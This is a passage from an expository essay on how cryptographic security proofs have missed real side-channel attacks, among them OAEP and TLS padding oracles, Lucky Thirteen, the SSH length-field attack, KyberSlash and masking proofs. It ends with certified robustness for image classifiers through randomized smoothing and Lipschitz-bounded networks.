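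Three yes-or-no answers can settle a choice among eight possibilities, since each can halve the number remaining. With a 1024-bit key, the padded message has 1,016 unknown bits, so an attacker who gets one bit per query needs at least around 1,016 queries. Manger calculated that about 1,100 would be enough, and about 2,200 for a 2048-bit key. Bleichenbacher's attack takes a thousand times as many because nearly all its early queries are rejected, as expected, so the attacker learns almost nothing from them.

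Manger's figures assume a decoder that reveals which check failed. He did not report an attack on a product, but argued that many decoders were likely to leak this information. The standard warned that both failures must produce the same error message, and a stray capital letter or full stop in one message would break that rule. A server might send identical messages but record "integer too large" in a log that many employees can read. Response times could also differ, since removing the masks takes extra work.

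The attacker could even lengthen the delay, because OAEP lets the sender attach parameters of any length and the standard suggested hashing them after the size check. Manger wrote that with 10 megabytes of parameters, one could "do the attack with a wristwatch". This hash involves neither the private key nor the secret message, so even a careful programmer would have had little reason to think its position mattered.

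Manger rejected the obvious repair, which is to ignore the first byte so that no number is too large. An attacker might then be able to change that byte and produce a different valid ciphertext of the same message, which would invalidate the proof. He proposed moving the hashing of parameters and other avoidable work to before the decryption. A draft of the next version of PKCS #1 already required decoders to make the two failures indistinguishable, including in their running time. Both measures leave the mathematical scheme unchanged and place requirements on the programmer that are not part of the theorem.

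### Padding in TLS

RSA usually protects only a short key, which a faster cipher then uses to encrypt the data. In TLS, the sender splits the data into chunks called records, computes a MAC (a tag that lets the receiver detect changes) for each one, and encrypts the data and tag together. IPsec, another widely used protocol, encrypts the data first and then computes the tag on the ciphertext.

*The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) shows that encrypting before computing the MAC tag is safe with any secure cipher and any secure MAC, but computing the tag first, as in TLS, can be unsafe even when both are secure. Krawczyk's counterexample is a cipher that writes each 0 as 00 and each 1 as either 01 or 10, then masks the result with random bits. On its own, the cipher keeps messages perfectly secret from an eavesdropper. But an attacker can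 flip both bits of a masked pair and watch how the receiver responds. If the pair stood for 1, it still does, and the receiver accepts the record. If it stood for 0, it becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the record. The receiver's reaction therefore reveals the original bit, and the MAC only makes that reaction easier to see.

Krawczyk also proved that the TLS order is safe with cipher block chaining (CBC), the mode that TLS commonly used, and concluded that the implementations of the time were safe. In CBC, the sender XORs each block of data with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. Krawczyk called the result fragile because seemingly harmless changes to the encryption could invalidate it.

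TLS contained such a change. CBC works on whole blocks, so TLS pads the last one after computing the tag, a step Krawczyk's analysis did not include. In 2002 Serge Vaudenay showed that an attacker can decrypt data using a padding oracle, meaning anything that reveals whether a record's padding is valid. Flipping a bit in one ciphertext block flips the same bit in the next block of decrypted data. The attacker tries up to 256 changes to a ciphertext byte until the padding is valid. She then knows what the corresponding decrypted byte must be, and she can reverse her change to work out the original.

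ImperialViolet's *Lucky Thirteen attack on TLS CBC* (2013) explained that the attacker has to detect valid padding even though the MAC check then fails. Computing the MAC on the ciphertext would have prevented the attack, since the receiver would have discarded altered records before looking at any padding. The designers of TLS instead kept computing the MAC before encryption and tried to hide the result of the padding check. TLS error messages were encrypted, but Canvel and colleagues found that OpenSSL sent them sooner when the padding was bad, because it then skipped the MAC check. The TLS 1.1 and 1.2 standards instructed programmers to compute the MAC in every case, treating a record with bad padding as if it had no padding. The standards acknowledged that a small timing difference would remain, but stated that "it is not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

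In 2011, Kenneth Paterson, Thomas Ristenpart and Thomas Shrimpton gave the first security proof for a model of TLS that included the padding in full detail. They assumed a secure cipher and MAC and sufficiently long tags. They also explicitly assumed that decryption does not reveal why it failed. In OAEP's proof, the same condition was part of the definition of decryption, where a reader could easily miss it.

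### Lucky Thirteen

Two years later, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* (2013) showed that real software didn't meet this condition. Their attack exploited the timing difference that the TLS standards had dismissed, which arises because the MAC's hash function processes data in 64-byte pieces. Computing the MAC takes four hashing steps if the data, including a 13-byte header, is at most 55 bytes long, and five if it is 56 to 119 bytes long.

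The attacker sends a record that decrypts to 64 bytes, of which the receiver takes 20 to be the tag. How much data is left for the MAC depends on the padding the receiver finds:

| Padding found | Padding bytes removed | Bytes covered by the MAC, with header | Hashing steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 0 | 57 | 5 |
| Valid, one byte | 1 | 56 | 5 |
| Valid, two bytes or more | 2 or more | 55 or fewer | 4 |

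A slightly faster error message therefore shows that the record ended in at least two bytes of valid padding. The attacker can then continue much as in Vaudenay's attack. With a 12-byte header, one byte of valid padding would have been enough to produce the faster response, and the attack would have taken far less work.

One hashing step takes less than a microsecond, so AlFardan and Paterson put the attacker on the same local network as the server and repeated each measurement many times. Every failed record ends the TLS session, so the same secret, such as a password or a login cookie, has to appear in the same place across many sessions. When they already knew the neighbouring byte, they recovered a byte from OpenSSL in 93% of attempts after about 33,000 sessions and in all attempts after about 66,000.

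"Lucky Thirteen" does not demonstrate the full attack on TLS, but estimates that recovering a 16-byte block would take about 8.4 million sessions, or some 64 hours on the equipment used. If malicious code in the victim's browser opened the sessions, about 8,000 might be enough for each byte of a cookie. The attack is much more practical against DTLS, a variant of TLS used for applications such as voice calls and games, because errors there don't end the session. In tests, about 520,000 DTLS trials recovered two unknown bytes with 93% success.

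On the web page that accompanied the work, AlFardan and Paterson wrote that the attacks in their current form posed no significant danger to ordinary users. They also explained how TLS could be attacked so soon after the 2011 proof. The theorem was correct, but implementations did not satisfy its assumption about failures, even when programmers followed the standards' advice. OpenSSL and several other libraries released patches within weeks. Adding random delays would not have worked, for the same reason as with Kocher's timing attack. In the long term, AlFardan and Paterson advised replacing CBC in TLS with authenticated encryption, which uses a single algorithm for both secrecy and integrity.

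### The length field in SSH

SSH also let an attacker observe how much data the server read before it reported a failure. SSH encrypts a packet and separately computes a tag on the unencrypted contents, which Krawczyk had also shown to be unsafe in general. In *Authenticated Encryption in SSH* (2002), Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre found weaknesses in the existing protocol, proposed modified versions and proved those secure. In their model, the receiver gets a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or an error.

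A real SSH server receives a stream of bytes and has to find where each packet ends. The packet's length is encrypted in its first four bytes. The server therefore has to decrypt the start of the packet and act on the length before it can check the tag at the end, a step that the model in the proof did not include.

*Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), by Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson, describes an attack on SSH in CBC mode. The attacker takes a ciphertext block from earlier traffic and sends it to the server as if it began a new packet. The server decrypts the block, reads the first four bytes as a length and waits for that much data. The attacker then sends data a little at a time until the server reports that the tag is wrong. The amount sent by then reveals the supposed length, and with it 32 bits of the earlier message.

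The widely used program OpenSSH first checked whether the packet length was plausible, which made most attempts fail early. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 32 bits from a chosen block with a probability of 2^−18, about one in 262,000, and 14 bits with a probability of 2^−14, about one in 16,000. Each failed attempt broke the connection, so a practical attack would have required a secret that the user sent repeatedly. OpenSSH responded in 2009 by preferring counter mode encryption to CBC. When it detected a bad packet in CBC mode, it also kept reading up to the maximum packet length before closing the connection, so the amount read no longer revealed anything.

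It is harder here than in the OAEP case to say whether the attacker stepped outside the threat model or the proof described a different system. The server's response to any complete packet matches the model's prediction, which suggests that the attacker was outside the model. But the function in the proof has no step for deciding how long to wait, and the attacker exploited that decision in the server. She only had to count the bytes she sent, without a precise clock, a power meter or a misspelled error message.

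### Padding oracles after 2018

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, dropped both RSA encryption of session keys and CBC mode. Earlier versions had never switched to OAEP. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) tested how well software that still supported the 1993 padding hid the result of its format check. It found that many commonly used libraries were vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack through timing alone.

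In M2Crypto, a Python interface to OpenSSL, the time to process a ciphertext differed by about 0.6 microseconds depending on whether its padding was valid. Kario used this difference to decrypt a message on an ordinary laptop in about nine hours, with 163,000 queries. In pyca/cryptography, another Python library, the difference was 7.5 microseconds and the attack took under four hours. Both libraries turned a padding failure into a Python exception, which takes a different path through the program from a successful result.

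OpenSSL had a subtler leak, a timing difference of just under 30 nanoseconds. Blinding protects the exponentiation, but the program then has to remove the blinding, which produces the padded message. OpenSSL's general-purpose arithmetic code dropped leading zeros to save space, so it handled small numbers slightly faster than large ones. OpenSSL fixed this in February 2023. GnuTLS, another library, leaked through a line of code that wrote to a debugging log, much as Manger had feared in 2001.

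For software that must keep using the old padding, Kario proposed that the decryption library return no error when the format is wrong. The library instead derives a random-looking message from the ciphertext and the private key and returns that, so the program using the library has no failure to reveal. Mozilla's library NSS adopted this method, which reduced its timing leak from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds but did not eliminate it.

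Kario's tests ended in early 2023, so they do not show how many libraries still leaked in 2025 or 2026. The risk persists wherever software accepts the older formats. When Kario wrote, the standards for encrypted email (S/MIME) and for the JSON Web Tokens used in many web logins still allowed the 1993 padding. A server that accepts TLS 1.2 connections may also still offer RSA key exchange or CBC.

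## How cryptographers widened the model and what still escaped it

Cryptographers have tried two remedies for attacks like these. Programmers can write code whose observable behavior doesn't depend on the secret. Theorists can add the leak to the threat model and prove that the scheme is secure despite it. Both remedies require specifying in advance what an attacker can observe, and attackers have repeatedly found ways to observe things the specification left out.

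### Five meanings of constant time

Constant-time code doesn't have to take equally long on every run. Its branches and memory addresses must not depend on secret data, so any variation in its running time should have nothing to do with the secret. That is the usual definition, but Brumley (2026), in *SoK*, distinguished five that have guided programmers since 2004. (This is Billy Bob Brumley. David Brumley timed the OpenSSL server in 2003.)

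| Model | What the attacker can see | What got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter, 2004–2005 | Which instructions run, in order | Data caches |
| Traditional, 2004–2006 | Every address, of instructions and data | Compilers, variable-time instructions |
| Intel scatter-gather, 2005 | Addresses, but only to the nearest cache line | Conflicts between cache banks |
| OpenSSL policy, 2019 | What she can measure from another machine | Attacks from the same machine |
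| BoringSSL, 2025 | Addresses, for inputs of fixed length | Loading keys of unusual length |

The program counter model reflected the practice of smart-card programmers. A program counter holds the address of the instruction the processor will run next, and in the model, the attacker sees every value it takes. If the sequence of values is the same for every key, and a given instruction always takes the same time, then the running time is also the same for every key. The model still allows a program to use secret data to choose an entry from a table, as fast AES software does, because a simple chip reads every entry at the same speed.

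Larger processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is faster than the main one. An attacker whose program shares the processor with the victim's can fill the cache with her own data, wait for the victim's program to run, and then time how long her data takes to read back. The slow reads show which parts of the cache the victim used, and so roughly which table entries. Around 2005, Osvik and colleagues used such techniques against AES, and Percival used them against RSA. Bernstein attacked AES using only coarse timings. Molnar and colleagues, who proposed the program counter model, had acknowledged that caches could invalidate it.

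These attacks led to the traditional model, in which the attacker sees every address the program uses. Suppose a secret bit b decides whether a program uses the number 20 or 14. The program can compute 20b + 14(1 − b) instead of branching on b. To look up a table entry at a secret position, it can read the whole table and keep only that entry.

Reading whole tables is slow, and fast RSA software relies on tables of precomputed powers. Intel contributed a faster defence to OpenSSL in 2005. A cache handles data in lines, typically of 64 bytes. Intel's code spread each table entry across many lines, so reading any entry touched the same lines in the same order, and only the position within each line differed. This was safe as long as attackers could not tell which part of a line a program used. Percival had already called such lookups "dangerous at best". Some processors divide their cache lines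 into banks, and two requests for the same bank at the same moment delay each other. The CacheBleed attack used those delays to recover an RSA key from Intel's code.

The traditional model forbids such lookups, so code that followed it would have resisted CacheBleed. But programmers apply its rules to source code, which a compiler then translates into the instructions the processor runs. In 2016 Kaufmann and colleagues showed that Microsoft's compiler had introduced a secret-dependent branch into constant-time code for Curve25519, a widely used key-exchange scheme. Antoon Purnal later found that the Clang compiler did the same to the reference code for ML-KEM, a new key-exchange standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Checking the source code would not have revealed either branch.

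### KyberSlash

A compiler can also produce a program without secret-dependent branches or addresses that still uses an instruction whose duration depends on its inputs. *KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) reports two such leaks in software for Kyber, the scheme that NIST standardised as ML-KEM. The official reference code had both, although its programmers had carefully followed the traditional rules.

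In Kyber, the sender encrypts a random 256-bit message, and both sides derive a shared key from it. The receiver decrypts the message, encrypts it again and compares the result with the received ciphertext. If the two differ, the receiver derives a random-looking key instead, so an attacker who sends altered ciphertexts should learn nothing from the output. Kyber's designers added this check to achieve chosen-ciphertext security.

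Decryption first produces 256 numbers between 0 and 3,328, each of which stands for one bit. A number near the middle of the range means 1, and a number near either end means 0. To decode a number t, the reference code computed

⌊(2t + 1664) / 3329⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down, and took the bit to be 0 if the result was even and 1 if it was odd. For t = 100 the division is 1,864 / 3,329, which rounds down to 0. For t = 1,700 it is 5,064 / 3,329, which rounds down to 1. By the timings that Bernstein and colleagues measured on an Arm Cortex-A72 processor, the first division takes three clock cycles and the second takes five. An attacker can craft ciphertexts for which the decoded bits depend on a small part of the private key, and learn about that part from the time the receiver takes.

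Compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with a faster multiplication, so programmers had reason to think that the processor would never perform this division. Anyone who inspected the code after compiling it with ordinary settings would have seen a multiplication. But programmers for small devices often set the compiler to produce the smallest possible program, and GCC then generally keeps the division. Kocher had listed division instructions in 1996 as a possible source of timing leaks.

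The second leak came from divisions that compress the ciphertext. When the receiver re-encrypts a message to check it, the new ciphertext can differ from the one the attacker sent, in which case the new one is secret. The divisions had looked harmless because ciphertexts are normally public.

Bernstein and colleagues used the first leak to recover the private key on a Raspberry Pi 2 in all ten trials, with about 1.8 million decryptions over two to four hours. With the second leak, they also recovered the key in all ten trials on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller, using 24,576 decryptions. This took less than four minutes when the chip timed itself and about 20 minutes when a separate device did the timing. The measurements were much noisier on a processor used in many smartphones, where the one successful attack took 36.9 million decryptions, 1,500 times as many as on the microcontroller.

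The Kyber team replaced the divisions with explicit multiplications in December 2023, before the scheme was in wide use, and at least twelve other libraries received patches. Bernstein and colleagues didn't investigate whether those libraries had been exploitable.

Some of them had found the first leak while trying to verify a Rust implementation of Kyber. They labelled each value as secret or public, and a checking tool rejected any division of a secret value. The tool missed the second leak because they had labelled the re-encrypted ciphertexts as public. Once they corrected the label, it flagged those divisions too.

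To search more widely, Bernstein and colleagues modified a tool that examines compiled programs as they run. They applied it to 1,283 cryptographic implementations designed to avoid branches and table lookups that depend on secrets, plus four of New Hope, an ancestor of Kyber. The run took 87 minutes on a 128-core machine and found secret-dependent divisions only in New Hope. A further run on key-exchange software flagged 556 lines of code in 139 implementations, but the researchers did not work out which of these an attacker could exploit. Such a scan also covers only the compilers, settings and program paths the tester tries. Brumley noted that the same kind of flaw has since appeared in RustCrypto's code for ML-DSA, a signature standard.

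### Attacks outside a library's scope

OpenSSL's developers narrowed the range of attacks they promised to resist. Until 2019 they decided case by case whether a side channel deserved a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. In May of that year, Roeckx (2019), in *[web] master update* published a threat model for the library. It excluded side channels between programs on the same physical machine, flaws in the processor, deliberately induced faults, and physical measurements such as power consumption. The developers said they might still fix such problems but would not issue CVEs for them.

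According to a note accompanying the change, the aim was to clarify which problems count as OpenSSL vulnerabilities. Brumley adds that every CVE creates work for the project and its users, some of whom run government-certified versions that they cannot easily modify. The developers therefore gave priority to attacks that someone with modest resources could carry out remotely.

In the 2019 text, OpenSSL also promised to work towards making attacks from the same machine "very hard". Its *Security Policy* no longer includes that sentence but still lists all four exclusions. Another library, Mbed TLS (2023), has a similar policy on part of this list. It offers no guarantee against local side channels other than timing, so users who need one have to rely on the platform.

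OpenSSL's developers later explained why they would not change their code to stop certain Spectre attacks. Spectre exploits processors that predict which way a branch will go and run instructions on that path before checking the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the cache. OpenSSL (2022) argued that even experts struggle to recognise vulnerable code, that countermeasures would make the library harder to maintain, and that no automatic test would catch every variant. The developers also regarded Spectre as a hardware fault that software cannot fully repair.

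A narrower scope prevents some disputes but causes others, as happened in 2025 when a researcher reported a timing leak in OpenSSL's signature code on PowerPC processors. The evidence came from local measurements, and it was unclear how anyone could use the leak remotely. OpenSSL's developers considered it out of scope. MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalogue, issued a CVE anyway, and the developers disputed it.

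BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, aims to resist attackers on the same machine as well. Brumley found that it leaks more than OpenSSL when it loads certain private keys. Some key files omit leading zeros, which makes the loading time depend on the key's length. In tests with artificially varied lengths, one timing revealed 0.61 bits about the length in BoringSSL and 0.003 bits in OpenSSL. BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but made no change, because their constant-time promise covers only inputs of fixed length and rejecting the unusual keys might have unknown consequences for users.

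This leak poses little practical danger. About one random key in 256 is short enough to omit a byte, and the attacker then learns only that the key's first eight bits are zero. Brumley wrote that every relaxation of the traditional model "has eventually been exploited", but his experiments on BoringSSL demonstrated only a leak, and he knew of no way to exploit it.

### Masking a secret bit

Constant-time code doesn't prevent differential power analysis, but the second remedy accounts for leaks of that kind too. In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner proposed the probing model, in which the attacker chooses up to t intermediate values of a computation and learns each one exactly. A program is secure in this model if the attacker learns nothing about the secret, whichever values she chooses.

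Programs can achieve this with masking, which Chari and colleagues and Goubin and Patarin introduced in 1999. To mask a secret bit b with two shares, the device picks a random bit b₁ and computes b₂ = b ⊕ b₁. The shares match if b is 0 and differ if b is 1. Each share alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever b is, so an attacker who probes one share learns nothing about b, but an attacker who probes both can compute it. With n shares, an attacker needs all n.

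The device must then compute without putting the shares back together. To combine two masked bits a and b with ⊕, it combines a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂. Multiplication is harder because

ab = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁ ⊕ a₂b₂.

If the device added these terms from left to right, it would first compute a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂, which equals a₁b. This value is always 0 if b is 0, but it is 1 half the time if b is 1, so a single probe on it would leak information about b. The device can avoid this by drawing a fresh random bit r. It computes one output share as a₁b₁ ⊕ r. For the other, it starts with r and adds the remaining three terms one at a time, so r hides each partial sum. The two output shares still combine to ab because r cancels.

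A power meter gives an attacker a blurred view of every value instead of an exact view of a few. Masking helps here too, as long as the blur is real and affects each share independently. Suppose she can guess any share correctly 60% of the time. With two shares, her guess at b is right if both guesses are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. With three shares the figure is 50.4%. In general, if she guesses a single share correctly with probability (1 + ε)/2, she guesses a bit with n shares correctly with probability

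(1 + εⁿ)/2.

The number of observations an attacker needs grows roughly as 1/ε²ⁿ, where n is the number of shares and ε measures how well she can read each one. When ε is 0.2, she needs on the order of 25 observations without masking, 625 with two shares and 15,625 with three. *Side-channel Analysis of Cryptographic Implementations* (Masure, 2025) describes this effect as noise amplification. If the attacker can read each share perfectly, ε is 1 and extra shares add no protection.

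The probing model does not cover an attacker who learns more about a value by observing it many times during a single run. Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues explained in *SoK* how later models deal with this. In the noisy leakage model, every operation reveals a noisy function of its inputs, and a number δ limits how far an observation shifts the attacker's beliefs on average. This model is closer to a real power trace but awkward for proofs. The random probing model is simpler, since each value leaks completely with probability p and otherwise not at all. A bit split into three shares then leaks with probability p³, or one in a thousand if p is 0.1.

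In 2014 Duc, Dziembowski and Faust proved that security in the random probing model, where each intermediate value leaks with probability p, carries over to noisy leakage. They showed that an attacker could use random probes to simulate anything she learns from sufficiently noisy observations. But the proof may need p to be as large as δ, a measure of how much the noisy leakage reveals, times the number of possible inputs. An operation on two bytes has 65,536 possible inputs, so the chip has to be extremely noisy before the theorem applies. A later version avoids this factor by using a stricter measure of noise.

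### Leakage assumptions that nobody can check

Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin had proposed a more general theory, called physically observable cryptography, in 2004. They allowed each step of a computation to leak some function of the data it handled, but assumed that data a device was merely storing would not leak. They showed that some familiar results fail in this setting. Ordinarily, if nobody can predict the next bit of a generator's output, nobody can tell the output from random bits either. The two properties are no longer equivalent once the attacker can observe the device.

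A security model must limit leakage, since no scheme can survive an attacker who reads the entire key. Stefan Dziembowski and Krzysztof Pietrzak's *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (2008) limited the amount leaked per step but not the total. Their cipher keeps replacing its key, so an attacker cannot combine small leaks to recover a whole key.

In 2013, Standaert, Pereira and Yu objected in *Leakage-Resilient Symmetric Cryptography under Empirically Verifiable Assumptions* that hardware engineers could not guarantee such limits. A literal limit on the number of leaked bits fails. One researcher had recently recorded 200,000 power traces totaling more than 1.5 gigabits, or over 7,500 bits each, while an AES key can be as short as 128 bits.

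Theorists could reply that most of those bits have nothing to do with the key, and that it is enough if, after each leak, a large set of possible keys remains that nobody can efficiently distinguish from the real one. Standaert and colleagues answered that this requirement is still too strong, because it must hold even against someone who is given a candidate key and checks it against the whole trace. In their example, the trace of a simplified AES chip reveals how many of 128 bits are ones in each of ten rounds. Each count gives up to about seven bits of information, so a single trace would eliminate all but a tiny fraction of the wrong keys. The example ignores noise, which would help the defender. But a real attacker has no candidate for the full key to check, so designers would have to defend against a stronger attacker than the one they face.

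Standaert and colleagues proposed simulatable leakage instead. An evaluator encrypts a few messages with a secret key and gives the attacker the correct ciphertexts, along with power traces that are either real or faked using a different key. If the attacker can't tell which, she could have produced essentially everything the traces give her without the secret key. A laboratory can test this directly, unlike a limit on information.

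Standaert and colleagues also suggested a way to make the fake traces. The evaluator encrypts the known message with a wrong key and keeps the first half of the trace. He then decrypts the known ciphertext with the same wrong key, encrypts the result, and keeps the second half of that encryption's trace. The joined halves match the message at the beginning and the ciphertext at the end. Standaert and colleagues proved a generator secure under this assumption when it uses each key for only two encryptions. They saw little hope for small unprotected chips, where a few traces reveal the key, and invited others to try to detect the fakes.

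In *Simulatable Leakage* (2014), Longo and colleagues told real traces from fakes by looking for correlations between the two halves that appear in real traces but not in joined ones. The assumption was at least testable, and this result ruled out the proposed way of making fakes, though another might still work.

### Masking on a real microcontroller

Laboratories that certify smart cards usually try the best attacks they know. Masure pointed out that a certificate obtained this way may need re-evaluation whenever attacks improve. A proof doesn't have this drawback, but it may require more protection than is needed to stop any actual attack.

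In 2025, Belaïd, Standaert and colleagues set out to make a masking proof apply to a physical chip. They identified two assumptions that earlier proofs had often left implicit: each operation leaks only its own inputs, and the noise in different operations is independent.

The first fails easily. Suppose a chip stores b₁ in a register and then overwrites it with b₂. The power it draws depends on whether the register's value changes, which happens exactly when b₁ ⊕ b₂, the secret bit, is 1. The two shares are safe separately but leak together because the program happened to use the same register for both.

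Belaïd and colleagues inserted dummy operations on constant data to clear the processor between real ones. On their chip, an STM32F3, two were not always enough but three were. They measured pairs of operations separately and together, with six million traces per test, and looked for any joint effect beyond the sum of the separate ones. They found none, but such a test cannot prove that no dependency exists. The clearing multiplied the number of instructions by 13 to 16.

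For the second assumption, cryptographers showed how to divide the measured noise into independent parts, one for each operation. The proof then holds for correlated noise, but each operation has less noise to protect it.

The chip had almost no noise. The proof used the leakage measure as a probability and required it to be at most about 2^−15. The measured value was about 2^13.4, or more than 10,000, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. Even on a much noisier chip, masking would require far more computation. Belaïd and colleagues calculated that an AES encryption with their most heavily masked design would take 4.33 billion operations, compared with 4,810 without masking. That design would still need a leakage measure of about 2^−30 to guarantee 128-bit security.

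They considered low noise a serious constraint but thought custom hardware could overcome it, and they expected better proofs to reduce the overhead. Their work answers part of the 2013 objection, because engineers can test or relax some of the assumptions behind a masking proof. In their own test on an ordinary microcontroller, however, the proof did not apply.

### Timing leakage in a machine-checked proof

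Timing is easier to include in a theorem than power consumption because the attacker's view can be modelled as an exact list of addresses. *Verifiable side-channel security of cryptographic implementations*, by Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues, includes timing in a theorem about the mode of TLS that the Lucky Thirteen attack had exploited.

They had in mind a recent failure in s2n, a TLS library of only about 6,000 lines that Amazon released in 2015 and that had gone through three outside security evaluations. Martin Albrecht and Kenneth Paterson found a timing leak similar to Lucky Thirteen, which Amazon repaired. Almeida and colleagues then found that a bug in the code meant to balance the timing had made that defence ineffective. A second defence, carefully chosen random delays, still protected the complete library.

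Almeida and colleagues wrote their own version and divided the proof into three parts. The first shows that the mathematical scheme is secure, and relies partly on earlier published proofs. The second shows that the program computes the same results as the scheme. The third shows that the instructions and memory addresses the compiled program uses do not depend on its secrets. Together, these imply that the program remains secure even if an attacker sees every address.

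The third part covers the compiled program, so it excludes branches that a compiler might have added. It would not exclude a leak like KyberSlash, because dividing a secret number does not change any address. Almeida and colleagues did not claim that their leakage model was the right one and left that question to "the wisdom of practitioners".

### What attacks cost now

Some attacks have clearly become harder to carry out. LadderLeak, published in 2020, recovers signature keys from less than one bit of leakage per signature, but it needs about 8.6 billion signatures and a program that monitors the cache on the victim's machine. Even imperfect defences can make attacks harder. Brumley tried a simple countermeasure for BoringSSL's key-loading leak. The countermeasure does not meet the traditional definition of constant time, but it raised the number of timings an attacker needed to be almost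 certain that a key was short from about 50 to about a million.

Such gains are specific to the leak that the programmer had in mind, and KyberSlash needed only one overlooked kind of instruction.

There is also evidence that widening the model early can prevent an attack. Programs often store private keys as text, and many libraries converted that text back into numbers with a table lookup. Sieck and colleagues showed, for OpenSSL and four other libraries, that an attacker who watched this conversion once could recover part of an RSA key. BoringSSL's developers had removed the lookup in 2017, before anyone published the attack.

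It is harder to say whether side-channel attacks as a whole have become rarer. Brumley's survey records how each model failed but doesn't count attacks over time. A count of OpenSSL's CVEs would be a poor substitute, because a drop after 2019 could reflect the decision to stop issuing CVEs for attacks from the same machine.

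## How a certified radius is computed

The threat model behind a robustness certificate limits only the size of the change to the input, so it is much simpler than the leakage models of cryptography. Calculating a certified radius is the difficult part. Researchers do it by randomized smoothing, by designing networks whose output cannot change quickly as the input changes, or by formally verifying ordinary networks.

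### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. Given an input x, g makes many copies, adds random noise to every number in each copy, and returns the class that f chooses most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f chooses the winning class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than

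R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ from Kocher's formula, so Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. The theorem also holds if the defender knows only a lower limit for p_A and an upper limit for p_B. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is at least 0.99 and p_B is at most 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so R is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

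Cohen and colleagues noted that a change of L2 size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255. The noise is far larger, with an L2 size of about 194 for a picture of 150,528 numbers when σ is 0.5.

The theorem holds because moving a wide cloud of noise a short way barely changes what the cloud covers. When an attacker changes x, all the noisy copies move with it. Cohen and colleagues worked out how many votes this could cost at worst, knowing only that f gives class A on 99% of the original cloud. In the worst case, all the points that f assigns to another class lie as far as possible in the direction of the attacker's change, behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. With two classes and the numbers above, that boundary is 1.163 from x. After a change of size d, class A still gets a share of the votes equal to

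Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ).

In the worst case, the top class keeps 91% of the votes after a change of 0.5 and 63% after a change of 1. Its share falls to 50% at a change of 1.163, where the predicted class can flip. No classifier with the same p_A can lose votes faster.

The proof does not depend on how f works. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger radius is safe for every f with the same p_A and p_B, although a particular network may be more robust than its certificate indicates. The guarantee applies only to g, so it does not protect a company that certifies g and then deploys f alone.

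### The ceiling set by sampling

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues first used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then counted its votes among 100,000 new ones. A standard statistical method turns the count into a lower limit for p_A. This limit exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, usually 0.001. The defender then takes p_B to be at most 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If the lower limit is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

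Even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt. If p_A were below α^(1/n), the chance of n votes all going the same way would be less than α. The defender can therefore conclude only that p_A is at least α^(1/n), and the radius can never exceed

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With 100,000 votes and an α of 0.001, the lower limit for p_A is at most 0.99993, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ. This maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 votes and 4.3σ with a million. Raising σ increases it much faster than collecting more votes, but noisier images are harder to classify.

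An α of 0.001 is a high failure rate by cryptographic standards. A defender who certifies a million inputs could expect up to 1,000 radii that are too large. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) called smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses for this reason, and argued that a lower failure rate would require many more votes. But the formula suggests that when the vote is nearly unanimous, lowering α reduces the radius only slightly, even without more votes. With the same 100,000 votes, an α of one in a million lowers the maximum certified radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and an α of 2^−128 lowers it to 3.1σ, provided the noise is truly random.

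A bigger practical problem is that ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues showed in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) that certified accuracy drops sharply if f was not trained on noisy pictures. Since 2022, researchers have also used diffusion models, image generators that work by removing noise, to clean each copy before classifying it. The theorem still applies because the cleaning step and the classifier together count as f.

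In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found that the diffusion model used to remove noise misjudges it and produces pictures unlike those the classifier learned from. They searched for the noise that misled the classifier most and trained the classifier on the resulting pictures.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Suppose a network computes a single score f(x) whose sign determines the class. If f has Lipschitz constant K, then |f(x)|/K is a safe radius, because no smaller change to the input can flip the sign. If the score is 0.6 and K is 2, an attacker has to lower the score by 0.6 and can lower it by at most 2 per unit of change, so she needs a change of at least 0.3.

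Most networks give each class its own score. The defender then uses the margin m, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm, the certified radius is

R = m / (√2 · L).

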